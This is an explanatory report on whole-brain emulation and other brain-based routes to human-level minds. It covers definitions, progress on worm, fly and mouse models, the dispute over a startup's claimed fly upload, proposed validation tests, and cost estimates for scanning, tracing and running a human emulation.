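# Who would control whole-brain emulation and other brain-based routes to human-level minds?

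## What is whole-brain emulation, and which other routes start from brains?

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. The model would do what the brain does because it would work the same way inside, down to single nerve cells or smaller parts. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have modelled the nervous systems of a worm, a fish larva and a fly, but none of these models is fully accurate yet.

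Whole-brain emulation would copy a human brain, the only kind of object known to produce a human mind. If it worked, the result would be a human-level mind in software. Companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do) want something similar, but their engineers design a network and train it on text and other data instead of copying a brain.

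Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) is a detailed recent survey.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that most people use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, by any method, when it gets the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation produces the same outputs by reproducing the original's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

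Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and let a rule f turn that state and the incoming signals I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second function turns the state into output: O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with its own rule F is a simulation if its outputs stay within some tolerance of O(t). It is an emulation only if F and f are the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This definition is too strict for real brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Anything such a model did would be something the original might have done.

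Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Nobody can run this comparison yet because no human emulation exists, but it is why Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts today's chatbots as simulations.

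There is no official list of what a model must contain to count as an emulation. On the website that accompanies the survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, propose a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". The model has to:

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate map of the brain's connections;
- include the different types of cell;
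- represent each neuron as at least a single electrical unit (a "point neuron");
- run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

The threshold for a "whole" brain is 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume on the website, and 90% of neurons in the survey itself. A model can meet either threshold without being accurate, because how closely its predictions match a living brain is measured separately. The ability to learn is not on the website's list either. Schons, who led the project, has stricter requirements in his guide: connections that grow and get pruned, neurons with internal compartments, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body.

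### Record, map, model

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals add up to enough. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. A human connectome would include about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

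Work on an emulation begins while the animal is alive. Researchers can record its neurons with implanted electrodes, which detect single spikes but cover at most a few thousand cells. They can also use microscopes and proteins that glow when a neuron is active, which cover far more cells but record the timing less precisely. Using light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics) and watching how the rest of the network responds shows which neurons drive which, while recording alone shows only which ones fire together. Researchers use the recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check the model.

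Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This process, called destructive scanning, destroys the brain, so researchers can't rescan it if they missed a molecule that turns out to matter. Electron microscopes are poor at showing molecules, which is a problem because the strength of a synapse depends on its chemistry as well as its shape. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it lets researchers label particular proteins.

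Modellers then write equations for each neuron. In the simplest models, a neuron sums its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold; more detailed models include the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers take the wiring from the connectome and as many of the remaining values as they can from the recordings. They test the result by comparing it with recordings they didn't use to build it, or by putting it in a virtual or robotic body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. They use any mismatches to decide what to go back and measure.

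In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed different capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and running the model. They did not include recording from the living brain. A main uncertainty they named was how much of a neuron's function can be deduced from an image, and that question is still unsolved. It matters most for large brains, because no existing method comes near recording every neuron in a living mammal, so a human emulation would have to rely heavily on function inferred from structure.

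The models are weakest on learning. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the physics is well established. Synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. The update rules govern these slower changes, through which a brain learns. Most emulation attempts so far leave them out. The memo compares the resulting emulation to an AI network with frozen weights. The emulation may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form a memory or pick up a skill. Measuring the rules is hard because the methods precise enough to resolve a single synapse destroy the tissue, so they can observe it only once.

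*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* draws an analogy between slightly wrong update rules and drugs. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines impair memory, without making anyone incoherent. An emulation with faulty update rules might still be recognisable as the original person but learn and feel differently. This is a guess from pharmacology, as there is no emulation to test it on, but it suggests that a convincing first conversation would be weak evidence of a faithful copy.

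### The 2008 roadmap and its levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that people could copy intelligence without first understanding it, using a complete enough inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. They expected thought to emerge from the resulting model as it does from the brain. They laid out a path from partial emulations, such as a retina or one circuit of the visual cortex, through worms, insects and mice to humans. They deliberately excluded ethics and personal identity from the workshop.

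Much then depends on how small the parts have to be. The roadmap has eleven levels, adapted from a scheme the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop. The figures below are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules of information processing, as in classic AI | unknown | unknown |
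| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
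| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level from 4 to 6. Two hoped that a coarser level would do, and two thought that parts of the model might need level 8 or 9, at least initially. Even within the majority's range, level 6 takes ten million times as much processing as level 4, according to the table. Finer levels also require the scan to capture chemistry as well as shape. Coarse levels need less processing, but using them would require knowing what each region of the brain computes, which nobody knows.

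Sandberg and Bostrom called these numbers debatable, and the steps between levels may be smaller than those in the table. The 2026 memo estimates that moving from point neurons to neurons with compartments, roughly the step from level 4 to level 5, takes about a hundred times more computing, compared with ten thousand times in the table. It is still undecided which of the two kinds of neuron an emulation needs.

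Whole-brain emulation relies on an assumption called "scale separation", which is that at some level, the finer detail underneath stops affecting what happens above. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing the logic of its chips without modelling individual electrical currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence. Carboncopies, a foundation that works on emulation, argues that an emulation's goal determines the resolution and data it needs, so a model for drug testing could require a different level of detail from one meant to preserve someone's memories.

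### Generic and personal emulations

A generic emulation works like a typical brain of its species, with the normal range of behaviour and the ability to learn, but it does not reproduce any particular individual. A personal emulation keeps one individual's memories, skills and character. Sandberg and Bostrom require its activity to be closer to that of the original brain than to any other's. They list separately the question of whether it would also *be* that person.

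The first emulations will probably be generic. No single animal yields enough data, so modellers will have to pool recordings and scans from many. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons therefore does not expect early models to preserve a personality. His optimistic date for a first human emulation, which would also be generic, is the late 2040s. Emulating a particular person would require a full scan of that person's brain, since most of what distinguishes one person from another probably lies in the wiring.

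### Other routes that start from brains

Emulation research could also help developers build AI that isn't a copy of any person. Before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they would learn how parts of it compute, and AI developers could use those methods. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection to the field.

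**Brain-derived AI** (often called neuromorphic AI) uses algorithms taken from brains without copying any individual brain. The startup Flourish is looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and hopes to build AI that learns continuously on far less power. It raised $500 million in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

**Neural organoids** are small pieces of brain-like tissue that organise themselves from human stem cells. They can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). Without blood vessels, they stop growing at a few millimetres. Researchers join several organoids into larger structures called "assembloids". Some want to use the tissue for computing.

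**Animals carrying human neural tissue** avoid the supply problem because the host's blood vessels can support a larger graft. The human neurons connect with the animal's own, and in some experiments they respond to what the animal senses. Most hosts are rodents, but there is preliminary work in nonhuman primates.

Other routes change the brains of living people, with implants or edited genes. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) treated brain-computer interfaces and emulation side by side as two kinds of neurotechnology. But a patient with an implant is already a person, with legal rights and a say in what happens next, while an emulation would start with no settled status. Editing an embryo is less clear-cut because nobody is there yet to consent, though the child is born with the same rights as any other.

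### Why control is a question

An emulation would be a file and a process on somebody's computer. Whoever ran the computer could copy, pause, edit or delete it, and could set its speed within the limits of the hardware. No employer or government has this kind of control over a person with a body. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer*, which quotes Sandberg, raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time so that it could deal with the outside world.

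Most of the economic interest in emulation comes from copying, since one trained worker could be copied as many times as the hardware allows. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, notes some emulation supporters' view that every copy is a distinct person as soon as it is made, so that deleting one would be a death.

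Outsiders might also take control by stealing a copy, which would run as well as the original. Eckersley and Sandberg's (2014) case for open emulation research depends on whether the computers can be kept secure. If they can't, openness may be the more dangerous course. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a firm was unlikely to pursue emulation without a solid prospect of owning what it develops, but they did not specify what that could include. It might be a patent on a microscope, the scan of a donor's brain, or the running emulation itself.

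## What has been emulated so far?

Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps for the worm and the fruit fly, and models that reproduce some behaviours. The table compares the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in September 2025, with updated information on the fly's map.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Among the largest recordings |
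|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | 150 neurons in the head, 1.7 times a second |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being corrected | Over 70,000 neurons, once a second |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 (male, with nerve cord) | Complete | Upper third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million neurons, twice a second |
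| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery |

Recording is further behind than mapping. No method has yet captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Zebrafish larvae come closest because they are transparent, which lets microscopes cover 80 to 90% of their neurons. But the glowing proteins in these experiments track calcium, which changes far more slowly than a neuron fires. Proteins that respond to voltage are fast enough, and one team used them to record roughly 30,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, though only in a single fish. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres.

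### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The worm's connectome dates from 1986. Researchers spent 15 years on it, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells). They pieced it together from five animals. Later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms, so the 1986 map doesn't match any individual worm.

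The larger problem is that a wiring map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strongly one drives the other. Most worm neurons don't seem to spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, in a way that depends on each cell's ion channels, and researchers have measured only a small share of those channels directly. OpenWorm, a community project that has been building a virtual worm since 2011, had to fill the gaps with values from other species.

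Worm neurons also signal to each other without synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between unconnected cells. One team switched neurons on with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs in the head. Signals often did not travel as expected from the anatomy, partly because of neuropeptides. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. The update rules are missing too. A real worm learns to approach a smell it has encountered with food, and researchers only partly understand which molecules strengthen the synapses involved.

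The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half of a real worm's, and a soft virtual body with 96 muscles. Its builders used an optimiser to find the synaptic properties that best reproduced recorded activity. The model has only one behaviour, which is to zigzag towards a chemical much as a worm does. Another group did not model the biology and instead trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting nine times further ahead would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

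Forty years with a connectome have shown that wiring alone isn't enough to emulate a worm. That doesn't make emulation impossible, because for most of that time nobody could collect the missing data. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. The worm may also be an unusually difficult case, since it relies on smoothly varying voltages and chemical signals more than animals with spiking neurons do.

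### Fish, mice and human-scale runs

Zebrafish modellers have mostly worked from recordings, because the fish's wiring hasn't been fully traced. One group did use a reconstructed piece of brainstem with about 3,000 neurons, and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of cells respond to the position of the eyes. Another built a robot fish that holds its place in a current by sight alone, but each unit in its network stands for a whole population of neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a preliminary dataset in *A connectomics milestone* that covers both the wiring and the activity of the same larva. Modellers need this combination to learn how structure determines function, and it hardly exists for any animal.

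The Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, inferring the connections from many separate experiments. The model reproduced typical firing rates and preferences for moving patterns. A later study found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, and the researchers had to adjust the connections. There is no comparable model of a whole mouse brain.

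Two groups have run networks at or near the size of a human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K supercomputer to run a model with 68 billion simplified cells of the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost ten minutes. Lu and colleagues later ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time depending on how fast the neurons fired. They took the connections from brain scans made up of cubes 3 millimetres wide, and the wiring within each cube is a statistical guess. After tuning, the network's activity across the cortex correlated at 0.75 with a brain scan.

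These simulations have about as many neurons as the brains they model, but their wiring isn't copied from any individual brain. They provide evidence about computers, mainly that memory and the links between processors limit such simulations more than raw processing speed does. They don't establish what resources a faithful emulation would need.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

Most of the recent progress, and the most heated argument, concerns the fruit fly. On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others published the complete connectome of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain of Google say it has 125 million connections and is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye or tongue to the neurons that move the muscles.

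The best-known fly model uses an older map of a female's brain, without the nerve cord. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a network of more than 127,000 "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, simple model neurons that fire when their voltage reaches a threshold and lose voltage between inputs. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same across the brain. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired. They checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were right, even though the model has no body, no learning and no activity at rest.

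In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered next to it. On 8 March Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, published a post titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and claimed 91% "behavior accuracy". Millions of people saw the posts.

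Two days later the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It joins Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
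3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets forward speed, for example, and two others steer.
4. Controllers in the body model, which had already learned to imitate real flies, carry out the command, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

The brain model therefore selects from a few behaviours, and the controllers produce the leg movements for walking and grooming. The Eon team set by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. The visual activity came from a separate model and had little influence on what the fly did, and Eon called it "decorative". The company wrote that nobody should take the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

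The 91% needs a similar correction, because it matches the score of Shiu's model before it had a body, and Eon's technical post gives no score for the fly in the video. A launch text on the website Human Progress gives the bodiless model's score as 95%. Shiu was on the team that built the virtual fly and also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, which reports the 91%. Andregg's post thanks Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, as one of Eon's advisers.

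Neuroscientists objected quickly. Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher who has long advocated preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X and accused the company of trying to raise money from naive investors. He wrote that the field most lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, and estimated that a true fly upload was years to decades away.

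Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* focuses on the body model. If that model can already balance and walk, it will turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, even random numbers, which hides the brain model's mistakes. Carboncopies has a stake in this because it is developing its own challenge for validating emulations. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Substack, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If the connectome were replaced with a three-line script that made the fly groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar and otherwise keep walking, the video would look much the same.

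Andregg told The Verge that he thinks uploading comes in levels rather than being all or nothing. The essay argues that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon used it, as would any other model that uses real wiring. That seems right. The brain model does fairly well against the "minimal brain emulation" floor from the first section, because it has nearly all the brain's neurons, their measured wiring, and spikes. It falls short on cell types, since its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit. But Eon contributed the loop, which adds very little evidence that the brain model is faithful.

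### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A group at the University of Washington answered Eon with a parody, *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that eLife published with three reviews. They used the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to drive the simulated body of a fly. They kept the worm network fixed and put trainable artificial networks between it and the body. They trained those networks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a target, until the legs moved like a real fly's.

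The fly walked. Since a worm's brain holds no information about walking on six legs, the skill must have come from the trained parts. The preprint concludes that lifelike movement is very little evidence about the brain model in the middle.

The reviewers agreed with the warning but not with all of the argument. One complained that the team claimed in the preprint that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but didn't run the comparison, which would have been easy. The same reviewer noted that the criticism also applies to much academic work that trains body models this way. Two reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically and walking is rhythmic too, so the worm's circuits may have helped. One of them asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't made it meaningless on purpose.

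The sphinx also differs from Eon's system, which had no trained network translating between the brain model and the controllers. It shows that good behaviour can come from a brain model that is wrong for the body. Testing whether the fly's own wiring contributes anything requires the kind of control the reviewers asked for, which two later papers included.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord to control a virtual fly, without any training. The virtual fly walked through nine arenas with 32 odour sources and reached 95% of them. It reached only 18% when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit. This looked like strong evidence that the real wiring produced the navigation.

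A month later Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and found otherwise. The rebuilt fly was less successful, reaching about 23 of the 32 sources, but shuffling the wiring hurt it in the same way. The original design included a hand-written rule that slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The brain model supplied one number, which set how strongly the rule applied. With the rule switched off, the fly found 1.9 sources, no better than wandering at random. With the rule on and the number fixed, the fly did about equally well with real wiring (23.5 sources), shuffled wiring (22.9) and a damaged brain (24.8). Shuffling had hurt the fly only by changing that number. The rebuild filled some gaps in the published description with guesses, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

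Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female connectomes in simulated bodies to see what the wiring could do without such help. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend them every time. The legs resisted when pushed, and this reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. An approaching object triggered a take-off signal in the male but never in the female. Neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within about a quarter of a second. A connectome with simple neurons seems to produce real reflexes and commands, but not the coordination needed to turn them into behaviour.

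### What would count as proof

There is no agreed test for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's main problems, and Eon Systems says it is drafting its own framework. Carboncopies Foundation argues that a test should measure how closely an emulation matches the original, not how well it performs. By that standard, a good emulation of a clumsy fly is also clumsy, and its neurons fire in the same patterns as the real fly's, even when the fly is doing nothing. The experiments above suggest more specific requirements.

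- The builders fix the connection between brain and body, and the pass marks, before they run the model. Minnick and colleagues did this for 15 known pathways outside the body, and seven passed.
- The model predicts recordings that its builders did not use, neuron by neuron, ideally from the same animal that supplied the wiring.
- It also predicts what happens when experimenters silence or stimulate particular neurons. Very different settings can produce the same normal activity, and interventions help to tell them apart.
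- Its success disappears when someone shuffles the wiring or replaces the brain with a short script, while the body stays the same. As Muñoz Arias found, this only tests as much of the brain as the interface actually uses.
- It learns and forgets at the rate the animal does.

No model of any species passes all of these tests. The second may never be possible in humans, so trust in a human emulation would have to rest on the method having already passed in animals and on any partial recordings the donor left. A personal emulation would also have to recall things the donor never wrote down, as in the diary example.

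Buyers need such a test because a demonstration can't protect them. A drug company that wants to try a new compound on an emulated brain needs to know that the model's responses come from the same mechanisms as a real brain's, because nobody has fitted the model to that compound. Somebody who pays to have their brain preserved has even less protection, because they will be dead and unable to complain if the emulation is poor.

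A company raising money has reason to call a crude model an upload. If the law protected emulations, the same company would have reason to call a good emulation a mere simulation, so regulators would have to watch for understatement as well as exaggeration. Andregg says that Eon takes seriously the possibility that its fly has experiences and is working to give it a rich environment. An inspector asked to enforce that promise would first have to establish whether the fly has experiences and, if so, what they are.

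## What would a human emulation cost, and when could one be built?

Nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain, so every estimate for a human emulation is extrapolated from small pieces of tissue. Imaging a human brain might cost from about $1 billion to several hundred billion dollars, depending mostly on the type of microscope. The optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and most people who have compared emulation with AGI expect AGI to come first.

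The money would go on imaging the brain, tracing the neurons in the images, working out the update rules, and running the finished model.

### Imaging the brain

Scanning a whole mouse brain with one of the best electron microscopes would take about 80 to 160 microscope-years, where a microscope-year is the work one microscope does in a year of running non-stop. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so the whole brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷. The best microscopes record 100 to 200 million voxels a second.

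The figure of 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain is a projection, although the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition is worded as if 20 machines had already scanned one in four years. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has reconstructed is one cubic millimetre. The projection is close to the estimate in *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 plan from Wellcome, a British research foundation. According to Schons, the plan was for 20 electron microscopes to run for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, with imaging costs of $200–300 million.

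A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, which gives 190,000 to 240,000 microscope-years. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) made the same calculation for three systems that laboratories have built and got higher numbers. The first three rows of the table show their results, and the other rows are calculated from the memo's figures.

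| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Price per microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, converted older machines | 1,500 | 3.6 million | $250,000 |
| Electron, 61 beams | 438 | 1.05 million | $4 million |
| Electron, steered beam (projected speed) | 140 | 333,000 | $500,000 |
| Electron, the memo's projection | 80 | 190,000 | $0.5–10 million |
| Expansion, standard light microscope | 370 | 900,000 | a few hundred thousand dollars |
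| Expansion, faster optics (not yet demonstrated) | 7 | 16,000 | $175,000–250,000 |

If an electron microscope lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years would take about 48,000 machines. Buying them would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion, depending on the price per machine, and maintenance would roughly double that. The memo's estimate is around $100 billion. Schons gets the same figure for a first human connectome by multiplying his estimate for a mouse by a thousand.

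Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. The best method for tracing every neuron in swollen tissue images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. That is faster than two of the electron methods in the table and slower than the other two. But a newer type of light microscope reads voxels 56 times faster, which cuts the number of microscopes needed to image a human brain in a year from 900,000 to the 16,000 in the last row. At $250,000 each, those would cost $4 billion. Spreading the work over five years would reduce that to 3,200 microscopes and $800 million.

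Nobody has combined the two yet. The fast microscope has only worked at resolutions too coarse to trace every neuron. Collins and colleagues also warn that expansion can distort tissue over long distances and that handling damages the gels. A human brain expanded 24 times would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up and could lose information at the cuts. The $4 billion covers only one round of imaging, which can label four to six kinds of protein. Labelling more kinds takes more rounds, and the cost rises in proportion.

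Much of the work is manual. Technicians would divide the brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, and each block would take about 1.5 hours to handle, or 2.5 hours with several rounds of staining. That adds up to 1.8 to 3 million hours, or a year's work for 1,000 to 1,700 people. The memo's estimate of peak staffing, including the workers who build the microscopes, is 1,500 to 4,000 people, about as many as a large factory employs. Manufacturers make only a few hundred such microscopes a year, so an order for thousands would be hard to hide.

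The images would also need to be stored. Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel would produce about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 16 zettabytes. At Collins and colleagues' price of $11 a terabyte, the disks would cost $26 billion. But compression software has already shrunk such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would cut the cost to about $200 million. Scanning the brain in a year would generate 600 terabits of data a second before compression. Google has moved data more than 20 times as fast inside a single data centre.

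### Tracing the neurons

Until recently, most of the expected cost of a mouse connectome was for proofreading, which means correcting the mistakes software makes when tracing neurons. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down Wellcome's 2023 estimate into $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically, and $7–21 billion for proofreading over 7 to 15 years. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly two and a half hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

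Schons now thinks that a team could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances:

- **Expansion microscopy** replaces electron microscopes with light microscopes. Payne expects similar resolution at a tenth of the cost.
- **Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, gives neurons genes for random combinations of marker proteins, which show up as different colours under the microscope. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ or 262,144 combinations. Software can then match two fragments of the same cell by colour, even across a gap in the images.
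- **PATHFINDER**, an AI system from Google, joins fragments into candidate neurons and rejects those that don't look like real ones. It increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images.

The $100 million figure is a forecast, and it is probably too low. In the same essay, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost "low hundreds of millions", and later ones to cost tens of millions because the microscopes will already be paid for. Barcodes have to reach nearly every neuron, but the viruses that deliver them through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Barcoding is a particular problem in humans because only living cells can make the barcode proteins, so a donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

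Proofreading a human brain would take much more work. Experts who corrected the human cubic millimetre spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain carried over to human tissue, the total would fall to 3.6 billion hours, or a year's work for two million people. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, wages would come to $36 billion. A human connectome therefore requires software that almost never needs a person's help. Many experts told Schons that they expect such software soon, and the need for human proofreading is the obstacle that better AI is most likely to remove.

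### The update rules

The largest unknown in the budget is the cost of working out the update rules, which govern how synapses change as a brain learns. Engineers know how much tissue they would have to scan, but nobody knows how many measurements it would take to determine the rules.

Each measurement would record that a certain type of neuron, in a certain state, received certain inputs and changed in a certain way over a certain time. The most direct method is to grow neurons from stem cells in small wells and wait one to three months for them to mature. Researchers would then stimulate them, fix them chemically at a chosen moment and image the result. Fixing kills the cell, so each well gives one endpoint and no second look. The memo estimates $30 to $100 per measurement, and the total depends on how many are needed:

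| Measurements | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

A million might be enough if every type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its neighbours. If the rules also depend on hormones, the cell's history or which cells are nearby, researchers would need to test many combinations, and 100 million might not be enough. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain, in which case even a very large programme could produce the wrong rules.

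Researchers could instead calculate the rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse, which would show the whole course of a change, not just its endpoint. But a recent simulation of one signalling pathway in a single synaptic spine took about 2,400 processor-hours to cover ten seconds, and learning takes minutes to hours. With current software, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. Better algorithms could lower that cost, whereas nobody can make a neuron mature much faster.

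Most of this would probably be a one-time cost. People differ mainly in their wiring, so a second emulation could reuse the rules from the first, with some adjustment for the donor's genes. Whoever worked out the rules first and kept them private would have a large lead over anyone starting from nothing.

### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of a fairly detailed model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The model runs 10,000 steps a second, each covering a tenth of a millisecond. Each of the 170 trillion synapses takes about eight operations per step, or 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for all of them. The neurons add only 3 × 10¹⁷, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

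Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain models need. (It is much faster at the dense matrix arithmetic in language models, but brain models can't use that.) Dividing the required operations per second by 67 trillion gives 209,000 chips.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, and software can wait until a spike reaches a synapse, then calculate what happened there since the last one. The memo estimates that updating synapses only when a spike arrives would cut the computing needed for the whole model by a factor of 10 to 50.

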